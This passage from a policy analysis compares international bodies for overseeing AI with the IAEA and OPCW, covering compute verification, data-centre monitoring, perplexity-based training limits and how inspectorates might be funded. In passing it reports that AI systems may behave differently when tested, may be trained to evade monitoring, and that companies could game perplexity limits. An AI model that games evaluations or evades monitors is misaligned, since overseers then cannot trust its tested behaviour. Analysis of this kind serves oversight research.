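Neither got a budget. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to support both "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions. Three weeks later the UN proposed cutting 18.8% of the posts in its regular budget, according to IISD's *UN revises 2026 programme budget estimates*. At the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026, a reporter asked how a system with no money would support the Panel. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding".

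The Panel's named funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the Panel has disclosed neither the amounts nor any conditions. They don't think this shows that donors control the Panel, but they recommend pooling the gifts so that no government funds a particular piece of work.

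Three UN organisations lend the Panel its staff, and Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, coordinates them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments had not wanted Gill's office to run the secretariat. UN agencies were competing for mandates and donors, and governments wanted to keep the scientists out of that rivalry. Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat sits in Gill's office anyway. That office is also short of staff. UN members turned down a request for ten new posts when they approved the office in December 2024, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

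The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, and the United States voted against. The Panel published a preliminary report in July, and its first full report is due in 2027. In the session that begins in September 2027, well before the members' terms end, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

### National institutes and the Paris Call

In 2023, Britain set up a government team to test advanced AI, and other countries followed. Their institutes belong to a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, but without China. The members compare their methods and run some tests together.

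The network has no treaty and no inspectors. Each institute relies on its government for money and mostly needs AI companies' consent to access their models. Some institutes are well funded by the standards of international oversight. In the mid-2020s the British institute had about £66 million a year, nearly as much as the regular budget of the OPCW. The American institute received about $10 million for 2024, although most leading AI companies were in the United States.

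In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, signatories recognise that the network can make test results easier to compare, and they agree to publish their own non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Companies promise to disclose the known risks of their models and to keep the means to shut the models down, including during training. They also promise to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories promise to share warnings of serious incidents but have not yet decided whether they need a joint mechanism for this.

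Published lists of the declaration's signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. The Canadian list has six governments, ten companies and four other organisations, according to Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain why Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone appear only on the Dutch list.

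OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed Macron's Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. It provides no money, staff or penalties. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l'IA*, 2026), so some of the promises may become more definite.

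### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia and several African states among the signatories.

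China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was the first to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members (Yicai, 2026). The organisation isn't fully operating yet. Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building up AI skills and resources in developing countries.

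RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technology and the promotion of safe and ethical AI among the organisation's objectives. China has not announced any inspection powers for the organisation or a scale of members' dues. As founder and host, China will probably pay much of the early cost, which would give it influence like that of large donors at the IAEA.

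### Where they stand beside the older bodies

| Body | Task | Money | Staff | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Yearly scientific report | Existing UN resources and gifts of undisclosed size | 40 members, with staff on loan from three UN organisations | None |
| UN Dialogue | Meeting of up to two days a year | Existing UN resources and gifts | Shares the UN's support staff with the Panel | None |
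| Network of national institutes | Comparing and improving tests | National budgets | National employees | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation and access to AI | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Paris Call | Shared promises | None | None | None |

All of these are at the bottom of the scale from the biological convention to the IAEA. The biological convention's four officials at least have a budget that its members must pay. The Panel and the Dialogue benefit from assessed contributions only indirectly, because UN employees support them and many UN salaries come from members' dues, which are badly in arrears.

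The Panel most closely resembles the group of experts who assess the ozone layer. But those experts advise the parties to a treaty that limits what countries may produce, and AI has no such treaty.

### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

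The next day he told the Security Council to use the Panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which in his view earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). National regulators do most of the oversight in aviation and medicine, so the comparison doesn't necessarily imply an international inspectorate.

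Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the summit and said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. Participants also asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries, and proposed regional pools of chips that these countries could share. Developing countries made a similar demand at the IAEA, insisting that technical help grow along with inspections. Guterres may need to offer such a bargain to win their votes.

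Leaders from more than twenty countries had already called in September for more human supervision of the most advanced AI, though France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The United States has preferred a different approach. That same month, President Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

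Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all of the persuading. The deadline is also short. The IAEA opened more than three years after Eisenhower proposed it, and negotiators spent six years on the inspection protocol for biological weapons before the United States rejected it. Governments could perhaps agree on principles and a testing method within a year, but a treaty with inspectors would be much harder to agree on in that time.

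### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who have looked to the IAEA as a model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour an organisation closer to the OPCW. The proposed body would typically know where the world's largest data centres are, send inspectors to them, and audit the AI systems there against agreed safety standards. It could also set those standards and coordinate the response to an emergency.

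Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, makes a good case for such an agency in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He points out that governments agree on more than their rivalry suggests, since few want AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to produce. If auditors checked that everyone with very large amounts of computing power met a minimum standard, no government or company would have to abandon its own precautions for fear that others already had.

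He also thinks the chip supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one because it depends so heavily on two companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce them. In the 1960s, the United States used its control of reactors and fuel to persuade reluctant countries to accept IAEA inspectors, and the governments that control chips could set similar conditions.

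This proposal depends mainly on the view that a technology's characteristics determine whether it can be overseen. Its supporters are betting that overseeing AI will be more like overseeing uranium than microbes. The case for the proposal would be weaker if people could train or run dangerous systems on small, scattered sets of chips, or if useful inspections revealed too many secrets. It also requires the United States and China to admit inspectors to their best AI laboratories. The nuclear-weapon states never accepted such inspections of their weapons programmes, so anyone who thinks powerful states prefer weak oversight will expect an AI inspectorate to have little access to those laboratories.

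Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's institute, has made a more radical proposal to move work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, into a single secure international laboratory. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has supported a similar "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Hogarth's plan would also ban work on superintelligence everywhere else.

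Baruch's 1946 plan for atomic energy had the same logic. An inspector who finds a forbidden project doesn't have to work out what its owner intends. But Wasil points out that governments would still need a way to find unauthorised projects, and they would also have to agree on who runs the laboratory. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would run Baruch's authority.

### Brundage's argument from Iran

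Brundage thinks an AI agency would need access to the relevant sites and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The IAEA largely had both, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran. Yet "bombs are still falling", Brundage wrote while Israel was bombing Iran, before the renewed fighting of 2026. A trusted agency can tell governments what is happening, but the IAEA's findings did not stop Iran from enriching uranium or Israel from attacking.

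The 2003 Iraq war supports his view. Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that IAEA inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and the United States invaded anyway. Wasil draws a similar lesson from Syria, where OPCW members suspended the government's privileges but Russia's position in the Security Council protected it from tougher measures. In all three cases, powerful governments' decisions mattered more than the inspectors' findings.

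Iran is an imperfect test, though. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, and Brundage himself thinks the crisis might not have happened if the agreement had still been in force. Relief from sanctions under the agreement gave Iran a reason to cooperate. The IAEA could verify compliance with the agreement but had no power to keep it in force.

Inspectors also could not settle whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel disagreed about it. Such a decision is harder to verify than large-scale enrichment. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects AI to have its own version. An agency could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars, but tracking the largest hundred or thousand would be much harder. The agency might also struggle to find out whether a company had switched off a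 safety feature that was slowing its research.

The speed at which AI systems can change could make this worse. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to negotiate if Iran broke the rules. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though others may take months. Inspectors who visited monthly would discover a sudden change about two weeks after it happened, on average. He suggests AI auditors might help human ones keep up, but says no one knows which risks this would work for.

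Brundage wants an IAEA for AI but argues that it would not be enough, and he seems clearly right about that. Governments that create one would also need to decide in advance what they will do when it reports a violation. Wasil adds that an AI agreement would only have to last long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems, which is a lower standard than people usually apply to the IAEA.

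### Science and discussion first

Guterres has so far focused mostly on shared evidence. When the Panel released its preliminary report, he said that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand," according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, also says that policymakers have to understand AI systems to act effectively.

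History gives this position some support. By the time governments discussed an atomic agency, Hiroshima had shown the danger. Experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe, and governments that disagree about the danger will struggle to agree on inspections. A panel is also quick and cheap. This one took four months from its first meeting to its preliminary report, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each full assessment.

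The ozone treaty is the best precedent for the view that a small secretariat can be enough, since outside scientists did the work that its seventeen officials could not. But ozone scientists could measure the air without asking chemical companies for permission. Tucker and colleagues point out that the AI Panel takes much of its evidence about AI's abilities from developers, even though it warns against letting them assess their own systems. Four of the Panel's members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

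The Panel itself warned that governments may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act, according to Xinhua. If companies withhold the most important data, or if governments accept the Panel's findings and still do nothing, the case for starting with science will look weak. Supporters of that approach can reply that a panel doesn't prevent anyone from building an inspectorate at the same time.

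### A network of national institutes

The Paris Call's signatories want to build on the national institutes that governments already have. These institutes employ people who can test advanced models, and some have working relationships with the companies that make them. They can start without a treaty or the agreement of China or Russia. Each government pays its own staff, so one country's unpaid bill cannot stop the others' work, as happened at the OPCW.

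This position addresses the problem of budget rules and unpaid dues by avoiding shared budgets. It also assumes a small central office is enough, as in the export-control groups, whose members do the work through their own licensing offices.

The network's weakness is that access depends on national power. A British tester has no right to enter an American laboratory, and an American president who lost interest could close the American institute or tell companies to stop cooperating with foreign ones. The network's record should show within a few years how serious this is. If companies give institutes in several countries early access to their strongest models and change their plans when testers find problems, an inspectorate will seem less urgent. If they refuse without consequences, the network will have much the same weakness as the biological convention's voluntary reports.

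A network without China also cannot reassure anyone about Chinese models, or reassure China about American ones.

### An agreement between the United States and China

The two countries with the most advanced AI could negotiate directly. In earlier work, Wasil recommended a "trust but verify" approach to AI agreements, like the one President Reagan took in the nuclear talks that led to mutual inspection of missile factories. A similar agreement on AI could start with a few very large data centres, without waiting for 190 other governments to approve a budget.

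This proposal should seem the most realistic to people who think that power decides everything, because it starts from what the two strongest states would accept. Each state would also be watching the rival it fears most, so it would have a reason to pay for good inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that mutual inspection could fail if it exposes military secrets. States are especially reluctant to let a rival government's inspectors near such secrets, and advanced AI has military uses. The two sides would therefore need ways to check a data centre without revealing much else about it. If trials showed that no such methods work, mutual inspection would be harder to defend than a neutral agency that keeps what it learns confidential.

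Either side could also end the inspections at any time, as Russia did when it refused to resume them under New START. Other countries would have no say in an agreement between the two, although their citizens would share the risks. The agreement would also cover less of the problem if companies in other countries caught up.

### No new body

The Trump administration is the most powerful opponent of a new institution. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to bring AI under central control. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want AI development to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown.

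A better argument for this position than dislike of the UN is that governments already have laws they can enforce and can seize companies' assets. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN Panel for paying too little attention to existing rules such as the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and China's regulations on algorithms. A treaty might also write today's idea of a dangerous system into rules that take a decade to change, and a body with a grand title and no powers could make people feel safer than they are.

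A single government can also act faster than any treaty organisation. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. Tucker and colleagues consider this a reckless use of executive discretion. The episode shows that the United States can switch off a leading model without an international agency, but users in every other country lost access, and their governments had no part in the decision.

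Some people think a small secretariat can be enough, but opponents of a new body want none at all. They rely instead on national laws and on companies' own interest in avoiding disasters. The country with the most to lose from inspections is the one arguing against them, which fits the view that powerful states prefer weak oversight. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that self-regulation works.

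National reports under the ozone treaty showed no sign of the illegal CFC-11 production in China, and reporting on AI could fail in the same way. If a company concealed a serious AI accident and other governments learned of it only from the damage, it would be very hard to defend leaving oversight to companies and their home governments.

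## Whether AI development can be inspected

Inspectors can only check work that leaves evidence. In the nuclear industry they can weigh uranium and plutonium, while in biology they have to judge whether a laboratory's equipment fits its stated purpose. AI development resembles both. Training an advanced model takes a lot of expensive machinery that is hard to hide, but the finished model is a file that people can copy.

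### Chips and data centres

Companies train AI models on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few firms can make these chips or their most advanced parts, such as the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. The research group Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A government without access to the main suppliers would therefore struggle to equip a secret programme as large as those of the leading companies. However, the suppliers' own governments would have to control the exports. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the IAEA has no export controls of its own and relies on states for them.

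*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China had 15%, so an agreement between the two countries would have covered about 90% of it.

Large data centres are also visible from space. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, about as much electricity as 140,000 American homes use. Epoch AI projects that the site will have the capacity of about 141,000 H100s and draw 351 megawatts in early 2028. Its researchers worked this out without needing permission to visit, using satellite images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can handle, company statements and what they know about chip supply.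 But they could not see what the chips were calculating, and a government that wanted to hide a site would not publish helpful statements about it.

The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Horinger is now about as large as the largest site was then. A treaty requiring inspections at every site of that size would have covered one or two sites in August 2024 and would cover many more now.

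### Copies, ordinary firms and better algorithms

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Brundage wants inspectors to make sure that nobody carries the weights out of a data centre on a thumb drive. Nuclear accounting would not help them, because it detects theft by showing that material is missing, and copying a model leaves the original intact. A model is more like a culture of bacteria, which anyone with a small sample can grow.

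Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If the best of these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three months, governments would have about three months after the release of a closed model with a dangerous new ability before anyone could download a similar one. A council that met once a year would not meet during those months in about three cases out of four.

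Ordinary firms use the same equipment and models for harmless purposes. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, sarin has no civilian use, but one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding the cluster therefore does not show whether anyone is using it for something dangerous.

Better algorithms may be the most serious problem for the nuclear comparison, because they reduce the hardware a developer needs. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations by a chip) to train, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. Much of the recent progress had come from algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

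The table converts such numbers into the equipment needed, assuming that a run lasts 90 days and that each H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network.

| Size of training run | H100 chips needed | Power | Share of Horinger's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | ≈320,000 | ≈450 MW | four times the whole site |
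| 10²⁶ operations | ≈32,000 | ≈45 MW | 40% |
| 10²⁵ operations | ≈3,200 | ≈4.5 MW | 4% |

An analyst with satellite images could hardly miss a 450-megawatt site, but a 4.5-megawatt site is an ordinary data centre. A developer could also use a quarter of the chips by taking a year instead of 90 days.

McCandlish's announcement alarmed some supporters of an AI treaty. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN had assumed that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, but worried that this might no longer be true. Vladimir Nesov replied that the announcement covered most Claude models, not all, and that the strongest had probably used more computing. He guessed that techniques new in 2026 had cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Two improvements of that size would reduce a run of 10²⁶ operations to about 10²⁵,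 and the chips it needs from 32,000 to about 3,600.

### Krawec's study of the IAEA's tools

The nuclear comparison is more useful when made method by method. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. It groups them by whether the information comes from the state, the agency's own collection, or other sources such as news reports and tips from governments.

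Krawec looked for an equivalent of each tool in model development and in computing hardware, then rated each equivalent on how complex it would be, whether governments would have to cooperate, who would want to use it, and whether it could be ready within a year. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and no one has tried most of the equivalents.

Many of the agency's tools measure nuclear material, so they do not apply directly to AI. Others do not depend on radioactivity, and Krawec discusses three of them in detail.

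The most promising option is a database. The IAEA has a system that searches the internet twice a day for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology. It tags each item by country and facility, and analysts then discard the irrelevant ones. A similar system for AI development could collect model releases, patents and chip shipping records. Krawec considers this highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent.

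Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore, and AI companies already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks. The companies could add incident reports and the results of outside audits, but they could stop reporting at any time. Many parties to the Biological Weapons Convention do not file its yearly reports, which is a discouraging precedent.

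A nuclear plant has to give the IAEA an itemised list of its material, and a data centre could similarly list its chips, servers and networking equipment. Such inventories get a low rating. Krawec thinks the idea is sound in principle but would need an international body with the power to demand the lists and keep them confidential.

These ratings mostly reflect how soon someone could start using a tool, not how much cheating it would catch. A public database is easy to set up, but a government with a secret project would try to keep the project out of the news. Inventories would be much more useful for accounting, and they score badly only because no body exists to collect them. The study is therefore weak evidence against an AI inspectorate, because founding one would remove the main obstacle the study identifies.

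Krawec also recommends combining several kinds of information, as the IAEA does. A company can submit a false list of chips fairly easily, but it would have more trouble making that list match import records, electricity use and inspectors' findings.

### What exists and what is still a design

The IAEA checks whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach. For AI, inspectors would need to know whether the declared chips are doing what their owner says and whether the owner has undeclared chips elsewhere.

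Some work on completeness is already possible. Epoch AI's estimates show that a small group can find and measure very large sites, and intelligence services can presumably do better. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a permanent monitoring network that would add data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them by whether they need little or no access to the suspected country, its permission, or special rules for chips. The methods that need no permission are the most developed.

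Inspectors could use software to locate chips. In late 2025, Nvidia had a working version that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Nvidia intended the software to be optional for customers, so it would not help locate chips whose owners refused to install it.

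Checking what declared chips are doing is harder. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers rate methods partly by how likely they are to catch a determined major government quickly and how well they protect the inspected country's secrets. If several approaches worked, anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. But engineers have not yet built or seriously tested many of the devices.

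*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes another plan, in which each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long. Auditors would check the logs, and the company would publish the share of its computing that went to making models more capable. In the paper's example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut that share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would be unreliable if a company were determined to cheat, but think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. At a company with 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, nearly twice the number the table gives for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

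Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how much of its research AI systems do. It also describes a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access like that of its own risk assessors. This would be closer to inspection than anything a treaty now provides for AI, but Anthropic would be inviting the evaluators and could presumably send them away.

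Methods for finding large sites exist, but methods for checking confidentially and reliably what happens inside them are mostly still designs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky for states. The history of the nuclear test ban supports this argument, although governments spent more than thirty years on the seismology for detecting tests.

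### The missing unit of account

Nuclear inspectors use a unit called the "significant quantity", an amount of material that they can measure and that physics connects to the danger. No one has found a similar unit for AI.

Computing power is the nearest candidate for inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, as a substitute for judging directly how dangerous a model is. Ideally, regulators would approve a model based on evidence that it was safe, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base a treaty on such evidence.

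A limit on operations would at least let inspectors work out how many missing chips should worry them. Suppose a site starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 3,000. It should have 117,000, but inspectors find 116,400. The 600 missing chips are 2% of the number needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but 19% of the number needed for a run of 10²⁵ in the same time, so the gap is more worrying if the treaty sets the lower limit.

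Governments and companies disagree about how much computation should bring an AI model under regulation. Anthropic treated 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish said that the higher threshold had left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would impose costs on small developers and help the richest laboratories. He puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

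Whatever computing threshold a treaty sets, better algorithms will gradually let developers build more capable models below it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), therefore proposed measuring what a model has learned instead of the computing used to train it.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity that new models may have.

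Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Different companies' scores are not directly comparable. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Manheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the values of −ln *p* add up to 1,200 for each model. If one model divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their averages per token are 0.92 and 0.71. A rule that stops training when the average falls below 0.75 would stop only the second model. Regulators could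 correct this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

Kaplan (2026) raised more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's own scores. He points out that perplexity does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or writing good code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but o1 scored much higher on Anthropic's scale of overall ability (142.5 against 127). GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but lower overall ability (137 against 149), so a limit based on pretraining scores could have stopped the weaker model first. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

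Kaplan also thinks that developers could worsen a model's score without making the model much less useful. If limits applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He says that flaws in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

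Kaplan works for a competitor, but independent evidence supports his first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference between OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

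In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support slowing AI development by limiting how low a model's perplexity can go, although they prefer other limits. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a company could cheat by making a capable model predict some text badly. An extreme example they give is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would probably notice that trick. To catch subtler ones, they would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

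That is far more access than anyone needs to count chips, and the code and data are among a company's most valuable secrets. Kaplan's additional measures raise the same difficulty, because outsiders could verify them only with the company's help. He would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Measures that track the danger more closely seem to require more intrusive inspections, and Coe and Vaynman would expect agreement to fail in those cases.

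Capability tests also demand more of inspectors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that someone who tests an AI system's capabilities must be as capable as the people who built it, which is not true of someone who counts centrifuges. Unlike plutonium, an AI system may also behave differently when tested, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising evaluations.

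### Training runs, deployed models and research

Vaynman and Volpe consider how easily observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. These two variables give different results for different parts of AI.

| Part of AI | Telling dangerous from harmless uses | How widely people use it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
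| Largest training runs | Hard, though the sites are easy to find | A few companies, at sites that also serve customers | Nuclear material |
| Deployed models | Very hard | Throughout the economy, and increasingly in armed forces | Cyber weapons and modern biotechnology |
| Research on better methods | Very hard, and small experiments leave little trace | Many companies and universities | Biological research |

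Large training runs are the best candidates for inspection. An inspector could not easily tell whether a model was being trained for hospitals or weapons, but a treaty could avoid that question by covering every run above a certain size. The Baruch Plan of 1946 took the same approach to dangerous nuclear plants. It is less clear how much else inspectors would learn at a site that also runs models for armies and banks.

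Deployed models fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where almost no arms control agreements exist. A chemist and a poisoner may ask the same model similar questions. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can keep records and refuse requests, and inspectors could check that it does. Neither the developer nor inspectors could do this for a model on someone's own computer. Inspectors might still be able to monitor the chips, because running thousands of copies of a large model takes a lot of equipment, but no one knows how many copies a dangerous use would need.

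Research is the part of AI development that looks most like biology. An idea that cuts the cost of training to a third can be sent in an email, and the people who have it may work at a university. Dean and Larsen's logs would help if progress depends on large experiments, which need many chips, but they would miss ideas that researchers can test on a few chips. It is uncertain how much progress depends on large experiments, and this may change as AI systems do more of the research.

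Whether research can be inspected also determines how long inspections of training runs can work. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train now would take 10²⁵ in a little over four years, and its developer would need about 3,200 chips instead of 320,000. Inspectors could watch the first companies to reach a dangerous level of ability, but they would probably miss many of those that reached it a few years later.

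## How an AI body could be paid for, with a worked budget

Even an AI inspectorate that monitored only the largest training runs would need annual funding for inspectors, analysts and a laboratory. Its founders could rely on assessed contributions from member states, as the IAEA and the OPCW do, but that system left both short of cash in 2026. They could also copy several less familiar arrangements, one of which has given a UN agency reserves worth about two years of spending.

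### Dues and gifts

Assessed contributions spread the cost over every member, and no donor chooses what the money pays for. But on the UN's scale, the United States and China would pay about 42% of an AI body's budget, and its inspectors would do most of their work in those two countries. Either country could weaken inspections by paying late, which is less embarrassing than refusing to let inspectors in.

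Gifts are quicker to arrange, since a few governments could pay for trial inspections without waiting for a treaty, but they are less steady. Voluntary contributions to the IAEA fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4%, in 2024, while its revenue from dues rose by 2%. A body that depended on gifts might have to dismiss inspectors after one bad year.

### Charging the inspected country

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that destroys a stockpile pays for the inspectors who monitor the destruction. The OPCW expects only €247,835 from this source in 2026, about 0.3% of its budget, because almost all the declared stockpiles are gone. Losing this income did little harm because the inspection work shrank with it. But states have also paid these bills late, and the OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) list slow reimbursements alongside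 unpaid dues as a cause of its recent money troubles.

A country or company with a huge data centre could easily pay for its own inspections. If it paid by the visit, though, it would have a reason to argue for fewer visits. A flat yearly charge for each site would avoid that.

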